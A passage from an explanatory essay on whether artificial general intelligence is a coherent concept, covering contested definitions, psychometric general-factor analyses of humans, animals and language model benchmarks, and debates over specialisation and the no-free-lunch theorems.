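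Some of this is persuasive, particularly the point about generality. Calling a model more general says little unless the researcher specifies which of the eight things it has more of. But the paper argues from examples and does not compare AGI projects with other AI research, so it can't show how much of the bad science is due to the term. People chase benchmark scores in narrow fields too. The paper suggests that if the field must have one overarching aim, it should be to support and benefit human beings, but this is no more specific than AGI. The paper also accepts that contested topics are not inherently a problem, so its case is only against AGI as a goal.

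### Who gains from a vague word

In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) argue that definitions of AGI vary mainly to suit the finances of the people trying to build it or the beliefs of a fringe movement. They say the term now suggests awesome power, as "AI" did before marketers overused it. They cite Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who said that we need not worry about the carbon emissions of AI systems because AGI will solve climate change. Nobody can check that prediction without knowing what AGI is supposed to be.

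This may well explain why companies like the word, but their interest in using it doesn't show that it is empty. Estate agents have an interest in calling flats spacious, and some flats are spacious. One of Hanna and Bender's own examples also complicates the link between vagueness and self-interest. Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly agreed on a far more exact criterion for AGI, $100 billion in profit, which also suits the companies.

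A more precise definition would therefore not be enough. Aguilera Briones compares a definition of AGI written by a company that profits from it to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates. Such a definition may be sound, but it is suspect as a public standard. Aguilera Briones suggests asking of any definition who wrote it, who gains from the verdict, who certifies the result, who can check or appeal against it, and who may change the rule later.

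### Clear from a distance

In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared reaching AGI to driving a long way to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. The destination is clear enough from far away, and people start to argue about whether the car has arrived only when it gets close. A driver leaving Chicago doesn't need to know the county lines, but people may disagree about whether a driver who stops in Santa Cruz, south of San Francisco, has reached the Bay Area.

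The comparison is a good answer to anyone who argues that AGI can't be real because nobody can say whether it is here. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan ask why, if AGI is so momentous, it shouldn't be obvious when someone has built it. The comparison bears on this question too, since a driver can end up in the middle of San Francisco without having noticed any border. But it doesn't refute their main conclusion, that a company's announcement of AGI would mark no sudden change in what AI can do and would give businesses and governments nothing to act on.

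Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, made a related but gloomier argument in 2026. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas with no single point at its centre. This vagueness did no harm in the early 2000s, when AI systems read postcodes or filtered spam and the term referred loosely to something much more capable. If AI had then progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a human, it would have met all the definitions at about the same time. Instead it became excellent at some things while staying poor at others, so it can meet one definition years before the next. Toner notes that serious people declared AGI achieved in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still thought it was a decade or more away.

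Toner identifies a different problem from Irving's. The Bay Area is one place with a blurred edge, whereas Toner's cloud contains several meanings that used to lie in the same direction. "North" works in a similar way. The geographic and magnetic poles lie in nearly the same direction from London, but in opposite directions for someone standing between them, who can't follow an instruction to go north without knowing which pole is meant. Defining the boundary more precisely would help with Irving's problem but not with Toner's.

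Toner therefore wants people to name the development they have in mind. Someone who expects a sudden change might mean AI that does all AI research by itself, AI as adaptable as a human, AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips, or AI that is conscious. Whether AI has automated research is fairly easy to check, but people would have many of the same arguments again over whether it is conscious or as adaptable as a human. For systems far beyond today's, Toner suggests "superintelligence", though she says that this term is also vague and works only because such systems are still a long way off.

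A concept can be useful even if it refers to nothing, as phlogiston once was to chemists. Better evidence that "AGI" refers to something is that people who define it differently still agree about some cases, whereas people who argue about ghosts have no specimen they all accept. No one counts a pocket calculator as an AGI, and nearly everyone who accepts the concept would count a machine that met every definition.

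### A championship with no scoreboard

Giving each meaning its own word works when people are talking past each other, but it works less well when each side wants to keep the original word for its own meaning. The philosopher W. B. Gallie tried to explain this second kind of dispute in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956). People who disagree about whether a picture is in oils know what would settle the question, but people who disagree about whether it is a work of art may not.

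Gallie's model is an imaginary championship in a game like skittles, with no points and no judges. One team bowls for speed, another for accuracy, another for spin. The champions are the side that plays best, and each team's supporters think theirs does. They can give good reasons and win people over, but no rule decides who is right. Gallie thought art, democracy, social justice and the idea of a Christian life were roughly like this.

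He set out seven conditions for such a concept, and AGI meets the first four fairly well. The concept must describe a valued achievement. Companies present AGI this way, though people who fear it would prefer that nobody achieved it. The achievement must have several parts, and people must be able to rank them differently, as they do with memory, reasoning, speed of learning and usefulness at work. The achievement must also be open to unpredictable change. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov, few people would have guessed that a later argument about machine intelligence would depend on the software connecting a model to a puzzle.

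Gallie also required each side to know that others use the concept differently and to have some grasp of their criteria. Most researchers who publish definitions of AGI meet this condition, but executives at Nvidia and OpenAI announced that AGI had arrived without defending any definition against another. People under the Illusion of Consensus fail the condition, because they don't know that they disagree and so aren't contesting the concept.

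The last two conditions distinguish a contested concept from what Gallie called a "radically confused" one, a term that covers two or more concepts whose users had no need to argue. All sides must accept the authority of an original example, or exemplar, that they are trying to live up to. For AGI the obvious candidate is the human mind. Chollet values how quickly it learns, Hendrycks and colleagues value the range of what an educated adult can do, and OpenAI's charter refers to the work that people get paid for. These definitions seem to draw on different features of the same exemplar. However, Gopnik denies that human intelligence is general, and Goertzel considers the human level arbitrary. The term also has two separate origins, in Gubrud's worry about machines that replace workers and in Goertzel and Pennachin's hope for machines that learn. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI has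 a shared exemplar, and the evidence is mixed.

Finally, it must be plausible that the rivalry helps to develop the original achievement as well as possible. Chollet's objection to tests of stored skill produced a new kind of test, which is some evidence that the condition is met. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* argues that this test became one more score for companies to chase. Gallie himself doubted that the rivalry over "democracy" met the condition, and thought it might instead inflame conflicts between nations. He added that people could reasonably decide that keeping such a contest going does too much harm.

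The concept of AGI thus seems partly contested and partly confused. Separating economic impact from speed of learning would end the arguments in which people simply mean different things, but people would still disagree about which of the two deserves the name, and further progress in AI won't settle that. When Microsoft researchers claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early version of GPT-4, as Aguilera Briones recalls, people largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether that counted as AGI.

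### Can anyone measure a concept that contains values?

Health is a thick concept too, and doctors measure it every day. A blood pressure reading doesn't depend on anyone's values, but classifying it as high does, because someone has to weigh the harm of missing a sick patient against the cost and side effects of treating a well one. People can disagree about where to set the threshold without doubting that blood pressure is real. In 2017 American cardiologists lowered the threshold for the upper reading from 140 to 130, which meant that millions more people were classified as having high blood pressure, though their arteries hadn't changed.

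Well-being is harder to measure than blood pressure because no single instrument measures it. A survey can ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, how they felt yesterday and whether what they do seems worthwhile. Someone who thinks a good life is a pleasant one will give more weight to yesterday's mood than someone who cares more about purpose, so they can rank two countries differently using the same answers.

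The same can happen with AI. Suppose system A scores 90 for reasoning and 20 for memory, while system B scores 60 for both. With equal weights, B leads by 60 to 55. If reasoning counts three times as much as memory, A leads by 72.5 to 60. The order of A and B depends on a judgement about what matters, but their scores don't. A system C that scored 95 for reasoning and 70 for memory would beat both whatever the weights, so values decide only some comparisons.

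Medical schools have to pass or fail trainees even though nobody agrees on what clinical competence is. Bowker and Atkinson advise them to combine several kinds of assessment, use expert judgement alongside the scores, state which idea of competence they are using, and treat the pass mark as a commitment they must defend. A pass mark for AGI could work the same way. It would also depend on its purpose. Aguilera Briones points out that false alarms that are tolerable when a definition is used to trigger safety precautions would be unacceptable when it is used to settle a public claim that AGI has arrived.

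Cardiologists can defend a blood pressure threshold of 130 because they know how often people with higher readings go on to have strokes. Researchers, by contrast, have not agreed on what a high score for general intelligence should predict about a machine, such as success at unfamiliar tasks or the ability to hold down a job. Until they do, they can choose weights and a pass mark for AGI but have no comparable way to test those choices.

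## Is there a general factor in human minds and in AI systems?

Psychologists have known since 1904 that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others. That year the English psychologist Charles Spearman calculated correlations between schoolchildren's results in different subjects. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that one does not help predict the other. Classics and French correlated at 0.83, and mathematics and music at 0.51. The ability to tell musical pitches apart correlated more strongly with marks in classics (0.66) than with marks in music.

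All of Spearman's correlations were positive. Hundreds of later studies found the same pattern, now called the positive manifold. Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, call it perhaps the most replicated result in psychology. To explain it, Spearman proposed that one general ability, which he called *g*, contributes to performance on every test. If he was right, the rejection view is wrong at least about humans.

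### How factor analysis extracts *g*

Factor analysis is a family of methods for replacing many scores with a few. The easiest method to follow is a close relative, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much of the variance as possible. Variance is a measure of how much people's scores differ.

Suppose a group of people take tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and mental rotation (imagining an object from another side), and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. If each test is rescaled to have a variance of 1, the total variance is 3. The first principal component, the weighted sum that best summarizes the tests, gives all three equal weight because their correlations are equal. Their plain sum has a variance of 6, with 3 from the tests themselves and 1 from each of the three pairs. The squared weights must add up to 1, which divides this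 variance by 3. The first principal component therefore has a variance of 2, or 67% of the total.

That is less impressive than it sounds, because three unrelated tests would give 33%. The share also depends on the number of tests. If *k* tests all correlate at *r*, the first component's share is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*. When *r* is 0.5, the share is 67% for three tests, 55% for ten and just over 50% for a hundred. Factor analysis proper, which separates what the tests share from what is specific to each, would give 50% in every case.

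In large, varied sets of cognitive tests given to people, *g* accounts for about 40 to 50% of the variance in scores. Some tests also cluster, as when vocabulary correlates more strongly with reading comprehension than with mental rotation. Most current theories therefore put *g* at the top of a hierarchy, above broad abilities such as reasoning and acquired knowledge.

Kovacs and Conway point out that extracting *g* isn't a further discovery, because whenever all the correlations between tests are positive, the analysis must mathematically yield a general factor with a positive link to every test. It is therefore the correlations that need explaining.

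### The same correlations without a general ability

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear where there is no general ability. Suppose every mind contains the same 1,000 small elements, and the strength of each varies independently from person to person. Each test draws on a random half of them, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths in those 500. Any two tests then share about 250 elements. Their correlation is the number they share divided by the number in each, which is about 250/500, or 0.5.

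These are the correlations from the example above, so the first component again accounts for 67% of the variance, even though nothing general produced them. With three tests, about 125 elements are in all three. With ten tests, only about one of the thousand elements is in all ten, yet every pair of tests still correlates at 0.5.

Kovacs and Conway cite a mathematical proof that correlations alone can't settle which explanation is right. Thomson's model attracted little attention at first because people found it hard to understand, according to *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable*. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues summarise objections to it from the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck. One is that some very narrow tests are closely related to *g*, although in his model they should draw on few elements. Another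 is that brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability, whereas damage to a shared pool of elements should weaken many.

### One ability, mutual help or overlapping processes

Spearman thought of *g* as a kind of mental energy. Later researchers proposed other explanations, including the speed of mental operations, working memory (the capacity to hold and manipulate information) and the efficiency of the brain's wiring. None of these is generally accepted as the single cause. Kovacs and Conway report that the condition of the brain's white matter, a promising candidate, explains only about 10% of the variance in *g*.

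They also give evidence against a single ability that people use for every test. Brain damage can impair spatial ability while sparing verbal ability, or the reverse. Scores on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of pattern puzzles closely related to *g*, rose by as much as 15 IQ points per generation, while scores for vocabulary and mental arithmetic rose by only 2 or 3 points in half a century. Defenders of *g* reply that such differences arise in the narrower abilities below it in the hierarchy. Kovacs and Conway accept that this explains some of the evidence, but find the effects of brain damage harder to explain this way.

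In 2006 van der Maas and colleagues proposed that abilities become correlated because they help each other grow. They compared a mind to a lake. Someone who surveyed many lakes might find that those with better water also had more kinds of plants and animals, and could extract a "lake factor" from the measurements. But a biologist would first look at how the parts of a lake affect each other. Similarly, better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, which make memory more efficient.

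In their model, each ability grows along an S-shaped curve and other abilities push it above the limit it would reach alone. Once growth stops,

*xᵢ* = *Kᵢ* + Σ *Mᵢⱼxⱼ*

where *xᵢ* is the level of an ability, *Kᵢ* its own limit, and *Mᵢⱼ* the strength of the help it gets from each other ability *j*. Suppose there are three abilities, and each gains a fifth of the level of each of the other two. If the limits vary equally and independently from person to person, the finished abilities correlate at exactly 0.5, and the first component has 67% of the variance once more. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, give the general result: a model of equal mutual help and a model with one common cause can imply identical correlations. One critic, Gignac, objects that *g* is already stable at the age of three, before abilities have had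 much time to help each other. Van der Maas and Kan dispute the premise.

Kovacs and Conway's own theory keeps Thomson's overlap between tests but drops the random sampling. Most tests, whatever their content, require executive processes such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions, while fewer require any particular verbal or spatial process. Someone who is easily distracted will therefore do badly on many tests that otherwise have little in common. Kovacs and Conway (2019) conclude that an IQ is an index of specific abilities, and that treating a general factor as the cause of those abilities gives "an illusion of explanation".

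Van der Maas and colleagues illustrate the difference with thermometers and economic indices. Several thermometers agree because the temperature causes all their readings. An economic index summarises many measurements but doesn't cause any of them. They think a common cause, overlap and mutual help could all contribute to human intelligence.

### Why *g* does not measure breadth

Kovacs and Conway imagine the last survivor of a meteor strike, who would still have mental abilities but would not have *g*, because there would be nobody left to differ from. Given the correlations between tests, a person who does well on vocabulary will probably also do well on mental rotation, but that doesn't mean the person uses the same ability for both. Jensen, a leading defender of *g*, agreed that researchers could discover a mental process by observing one person, but could discover a factor only by comparing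 several.

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that the strength of a general factor doesn't measure how broad anyone's abilities are, which matters for AGI. A hundred pocket calculators with batteries in different states of decay would show a strong general factor on tests of addition, multiplication and division, because those with failing batteries would get all three wrong. Yet none of them can do anything except arithmetic. A hundred identical polymaths would show no general factor, because their scores wouldn't differ.

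### Mice, monkeys and pigeons

A general factor in other species would at least show that the pattern doesn't depend on schooling or language. Researchers have reported one in mice, dogs, non-human primates and some birds. In mice it accounts for 23 to 44% of the variance, according to *A Modular Mind?*, a study of seven primate species. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, chose pigeons partly because researchers can run experiments on the causes of *g* in animal brains that they can't run on people.

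Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, judge the studies of rodents and primates consistent with general intelligence, by which they mean reasoning and flexible behaviour. But they want independent evidence that the statistical factor reflects these abilities. An animal can look clever without being flexible. A digging wasp that is interrupted while measuring a hole for its larva, for example, has to restart its routine. They suggest that differences in learned skills between individuals or populations of the same species are better evidence. For example, chimpanzees from communities that use tools see a stick as a potential tool, while others do not. Rodent studies increasingly meet their criteria, but few researchers have applied these criteria to primates or birds.

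Critics replied in the same journal. In *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argue that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction that implies nothing about how an animal's mind works or evolved. Arden and Zietsch (2017) state their objection in the title of their reply, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. Thomson's model supports the same objection for humans.

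The correlations in animals are also weak. *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (Poirier, 2020) pooled 555 of them and found an average of 0.185. Five tests that all correlated at that level would give a first component that explained 35% of the variance, which is well within the range for mice. The percentages therefore make the animal evidence look stronger than it is. Even a strong factor might have different causes in different species. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* mentions a proposal that animals rely more on learned associations in such tests, while humans rely more on rules.

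### Factor studies of language models

To run the same analysis on AI, researchers treat each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. The early results seemed to conflict. In 2023 Burnell and an earlier group of colleagues found three factors, which they labelled reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. The average correlation between their tests appears to have been 0.56, judging by the review in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). In 2024 Ilić and Gignac found a single general factor in a much larger sample of 591 models, where the average correlation was 0.73. They preferred to call it achievement rather than intelligence, because it resembled acquired knowledge and they saw little evidence that the models could solve unfamiliar problems.

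*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) suggests that the disagreement is partly about how to divide up the same data. A single factor fitted its benchmark scores, and any separate factors would probably have been almost perfectly correlated. Some tests were still correlated after the general factor was removed. Models that did well on exam questions in many subjects also tended to do well on school arithmetic, as one might expect, since both tests include mathematics. More surprisingly, models that were good at common-sense completions tended to do worse on a test of factual accuracy.

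Analyses of newer models also find one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) treats this partly as a fault in the tests, many of which seem to measure the same thing. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) collected scores for models released between 2019 and 2025 to see whether the factor was getting stronger. The research organisation Epoch AI analysed a wider range of tests, including computer use and vision, in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

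| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variance in the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer, five tests | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, five tests, time trend removed | 19 | 5 | 77% |
| Krakauer, six tests | 9 | 6 | 62% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About half |

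The percentages aren't strictly comparable, since the methods differ and a short set of tests gives a higher figure. But most are above the 40 to 50% typical of humans. On this evidence alone, AI models would have a stronger general factor than people do.

### Why the sample matters

Much of that strength comes from mixing old models with new ones. For example, scores for mathematics and general knowledge might be unrelated in one year's batch of models, with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 5 points on each test. The next year's batch might be the same except that it averages 20 points higher on both tests. The correlation is 0 within each year, but pooling the two years raises it to 0.8 because the newer models are better at both. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own data, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

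Krakauer removed the part of each model's score that its release date predicted. The first component's share of the variance then fell from 90% to 77%, so the passage of time alone doesn't explain the general factor.

The first component's share also depends on the choice of tests. When Krakauer added a sixth test, a harder version of the general-knowledge exam, the share dropped to 62%. Some of that drop may be because only nine models had taken all six tests. Scores on the added test were almost uncorrelated (0.04) with scores for writing short programs.

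The choice of models also affects the correlations between benchmark scores. A general-purpose language model can at least attempt most benchmarks, and models that can't are left out of the data. If researchers added AlphaGo, a chess engine and a program that reads X-rays, and gave each a zero on every benchmark it couldn't attempt, the correlations would fall, and some might become negative. Human samples don't vary in this way, because anyone who can play Go can also attempt many other kinds of tasks.

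Finally, nearly all the models learned from overlapping collections of internet text and share the same basic design. A company that gathers more and better text will improve its model's performance in history, law and chemistry at once, even if these subjects draw on separate parts of the text. This would be Thomson's model with documents in place of mental elements.

The "fall" in Krakauer's title is a drop in the first component's share, from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% among those released in the following six months. Krakauer attributes it to companies moving from a common recipe of bigger models and more data to more specialised designs. This explanation may be right, but each figure comes from only seven models. Newer models were also approaching full marks on some of the tests, which leaves less room for scores to differ and can weaken correlations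 by itself. Among the four models released after September 2024 that had complete scores, a second factor seemed to emerge, but Krakauer says four are too few to confirm it.

Krakauer also found that most correlations between tests turned negative after removing the general factor, and concluded that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. The negative correlations are weaker evidence of trade-offs than they seem, because subtracting a component to which five tests contribute about equally leaves remainders that roughly cancel out. The average correlation between those remainders has to be close to −0.25 whether or not there is any trade-off, and Krakauer's was −0.24. The correlations that stayed positive are more informative. They linked competition mathematics with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming.

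### The Epoch Capabilities Index and what it leaves out

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the general factor to track AI progress. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, on the assumption that a model's expected score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as its ability increases. An old model can be compared with a new one even if they never took the same useful test, because other models link them. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The index combined 39 benchmarks when Epoch AI published its analysis of components, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced seven more in July.

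A single number summarizes a model's benchmark performance fairly well. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between two benchmarks' rankings of the models. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind and still 0.68 for those of different kinds. The index is less useful for specialized models, which can score low despite being very good in their own field.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in ability as the step from 85 to 100. A ten-point rise on the index may likewise represent a larger improvement at one end of the scale than at the other, so a straight line on a chart isn't proof of steady progress.

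Epoch AI also found a second component, which was borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at working independently on a computer but weaker at vision and the hardest mathematics. The five highest scorers were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so the analyst called it "Claudiness". These models date from 2024 and 2025, and later Claude models are much stronger at mathematics. Epoch AI had also used the scores of similar models to fill in missing ones, which can make patterns look tidier than they are.

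The analysis uses this small second component to examine why the first is so large, and describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers must work on each one, but customers want them all and companies can afford to develop them. A company's models would then do well across these abilities, but adding a new one would take separate work.

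Benchmark scores look much the same in the deep and contingent worlds. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Companies' heavy spending on industry-specific training data is stronger evidence, though such training might also improve performance elsewhere. The system view doesn't depend on the deep world, since a model with a thousand separately acquired skills would still be broad, although we couldn't count on it to do well at an unfamiliar task.

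### Strange intelligence

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, argues that AI abilities are too uneven to fit on a single scale. They call an intelligence more familiar the more it resembles ours, so a dog's is fairly familiar, an octopus's is less so, and AI is the strangest that people have met. They expect AI to keep combining superhuman abilities with failures that few humans would make.

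Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example of strangeness is the image classifier, a program that labels pictures. Changes to a picture that no human would notice can make a classifier give an absurd answer, and critics have taken this as proof that the program learned nothing real. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments suggesting that the program was responding consistently to features that are in the picture but that people can't see. Humans have weaknesses too, such as being fooled by optical illusions, and nobody concludes from these that humans lack general intelligence.

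Current language models are uneven too. In July 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best model scored 56% on a test in which AI can work alone for weeks to rebuild real programs, some with tens of thousands of lines of code. GPT-6 Astra's score on Chollet's puzzles differed by 37 points between two harnesses. A person might do somewhat better with a notepad, but a difference that large would seem very odd.

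Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that there is no correct list of goals and environments for measuring intelligence, and no correct way to weight them. So if one formula gave a system an intelligence of 3.56, another, equally reasonable formula would give it a quite different score. They add that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that abilities are weakly correlated.

That condition matters because the abilities in the factor studies are strongly correlated, so the choice of weights makes less difference to the ranking. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also cite the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that human skills correlate poorly, which is hard to reconcile with the positive manifold. Their argument therefore does little to undermine rankings of similar AI models, or of people on ordinary mental tests.

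The case against putting people and machines on the same scale is much stronger. All language models could share one odd pattern of strengths and weaknesses and differ only in how good they were overall. They would then show a strong general factor among themselves while being nothing like people. A person who beats every model at making sense of a cluttered room, but loses to all of them at recalling case law, has no definite place in their ranking. This is a problem for the phrase "human-level". It also makes a high IQ score less meaningful for a machine, because the link between IQ puzzles and other abilities comes from studies of people, and researchers would have to establish it again for AI.

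### Is general intelligence outmoded science?

General intelligence is not outmoded as a description of people's test scores. Krakauer notes that versions of *g* drawn from different sets of tests correlate above 0.95, even though separate researchers designed the tests to measure different things. *G* also predicts school results, job performance and health, and Burkart and colleagues report that it predicts them better than specific abilities do on their own. Vallor's comparison with phlogiston doesn't fit a measure this consistent and predictive.

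Vallor's case is stronger if "general intelligence" means a single inner cause. After more than a century, nobody has identified one, and distinct abilities that overlap or help one another can explain the same correlations. Either explanation could be the "richer scientific frame" that she asks for, since both account for the positive manifold, which a bare list of capabilities does not. But explaining *g* in terms of other things doesn't eliminate it, just as explaining temperature by the motion of molecules doesn't eliminate temperature. Researchers might have to abandon Spearman's idea of a single ability, but they could still use *g* as a summary of the correlations.

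The evidence for a general factor is weaker for AI systems than for humans. Krakauer ends by calling for less emphasis on general intelligence and cites Vallor, although one dominant factor appeared in every sample large enough to test. The more serious weakness is that Krakauer and Epoch AI relate the factor only to scores on other benchmarks, many of which developers try to raise. Human *g* became accepted partly because it predicted outcomes other than test scores.

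To find out whether something deeper explains the scores, Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that none of them trained on and checking whether the results follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure what would count as unusual. The new benchmarks that attract attention also tend to be ones on which the best models do badly, so published tests are not a fair sample of unfamiliar tasks.

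## Can any system, human or machine, be general across all environments?

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". His reason differed from Vallor's. He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is specialised. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports both sides of the exchange.

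Universal intelligence is a technical term for the ability to act intelligently in every environment a computer could simulate. Hassabis conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from, but still called human brains "extremely general". The two men therefore agree more than their tone suggests, but they disagree about whether something that can't do everything can be general.

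### Chess, and problems nobody can imagine

LeCun's main example was chess. He said people are bad at it because they lack the speed and memory to search the branching sequences of moves. In a Dædalus interview (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*), he added that if humans had general intelligence, a $30 gadget couldn't beat them. Hassabis answered that it was amazing that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

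Fast Company (2025) reports that many researchers in AI and neuroscience disagree with LeCun. They object that losing to a machine at chess shows that people play chess less well than the machine, not that they can do fewer kinds of things. A general practitioner who knows less about hearts than a cardiologist is still a generalist.

LeCun also argued that people seem general to themselves because they only consider problems they can think of, and there are many they can't imagine. Simple arithmetic supports him. A problem with 60 yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no answer has 2⁶⁰ possible combinations of inputs, about 1.15 quintillion, and each combination needs an answer. Listing the answers to one such problem would fill about 144,000 one-terabyte drives. Nearly all of these problems have no pattern, so their answers can't be described in much less space than the full list, and no brain could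 store or learn them.

But nobody could set such a problem either, or benefit from the answer. Someone who can't read lacks an ability, but it is much less clear that someone who doesn't know a random list of a quintillion answers does.

### A proposal to drop generality

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (February 2026), Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a fourth co-author develop the argument. They distinguish two reasons for calling humans general. One is that an educated person can do many kinds of things, such as plan, walk, see and think abstractly. The other is that humans as a species can specialise in almost anything, from medicine to plumbing. They consider both reasons circular, because each defines generality by what humans do and then presents humans as the model of it. They argue that even Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards.

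Definitions of AGI differ on whether a system must already be able to do tasks or only be able to learn them. They also differ on which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or only the important things humans can do. Under OpenAI's charter, for example, a system must already be able to do economically valuable human work, whereas Chollet's definition is about learning.

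They argue that a good definition must describe something that could exist, be consistent and allow people to measure progress. They reject definitions that cover every computable task because no finite system could meet them. They reject definitions that cover fewer tasks as inconsistent, because these use the word "general" but leave tasks out. No definition of AGI could pass both tests on their reading of "general" as "covering everything". But people rarely use the word that way. For example, a hospital can be called general without treating every disease.

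As a replacement, Goldfeder and colleagues propose **superhuman adaptable intelligence** (SAI). An SAI could adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills. They expect progress to come from specialised systems, and suggest that folding proteins and folding laundry should be left to different AIs. Their main example is AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. They also cite "negative transfer", in which training a model on one task makes it worse at another.

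One argument for specialisation is that a system dividing a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks can give almost none to each. This assumes that each task needs its own share, but a child who has learned to carry digits can add any of infinitely many pairs of numbers without learning each sum separately. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning one task can help with others that share its structure. They also allow that one system might match the specialists if it developed specialised parts, as in models that send different queries to different groups of parameters. Such a system could still be general as a whole.

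SAI also requires great breadth. A system that could learn to beat people at every human task would satisfy many existing definitions of AGI, at least once it had practised. And SAI's measure is incomplete without a choice of tasks. Suppose one machine learns a language in an hour and juggling in a year, while another takes a month for each. Which one learns faster overall depends on how much juggling matters. Goldfeder and colleagues say they have not yet defined usefulness and consider the choice largely separate from their argument, but it determines which machine is closer to SAI.

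LeCun told Manyika that he had no doubt machines would one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, but that he disagreed with the word "general".

### No free lunch

Both sides of the dispute appeal to the "no free lunch" theorems, which the mathematician and physicist David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. In machine learning, the theorems concern how well a program can predict cases it has not seen.

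Suppose a program knows that three kinds of berry are safe to eat, and has to say whether two new kinds are safe. Each new kind is either safe or unsafe, so there are four possibilities. The table shows how many of the two new kinds the program gets right in each case, for two of its possible guesses.

| What is true | Guess: both safe | Guess: only the first safe |
|---|---|---|
| Both are safe | 2 | 1 |
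| Only the first is safe | 1 | 2 |
| Only the second is safe | 1 | 0 |
| Neither is safe | 0 | 1 |
| **Average** | **1 of 2** | **1 of 2** |

The two remaining guesses also average one right out of two. So if all four possibilities are equally likely, every program averages 50%, however it reasons from the first three berries. Under that assumption, those berries provide no evidence, because seeing them leaves all four possibilities equally likely.

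In the real world, berries from related plants often resemble each other. Suppose that, after three safe berries, there is a 70% chance that both new ones are safe and a 10% chance of each of the other three outcomes. Guessing "both safe" now gets 80% right on average, and guessing "neither safe" gets 20%. A program that expects new cases to resemble old ones does better than chance here, but it would do worse than chance in a world where poisonous berries usually followed safe ones.

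Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real problems share enough structure for one learner to handle many of them. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, while a typical random string has none much shorter than itself. The chance that a random string can be shortened by 20 bits is at most about one in 500,000. Real data usually compress much more than that, so they are very different from the uniformly random data that the theorem assumes.

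Goldblum and colleagues gave image-recognition networks tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on adverts, rearranged as images. The networks still fitted the correct answers more readily than random ones, although the tables had none of the spatial structure of a photograph. In another experiment, language models assigned higher probabilities to simple number sequences than to complicated ones, even before any training. A bias towards simple patterns therefore seems useful in fields that have little else in common.

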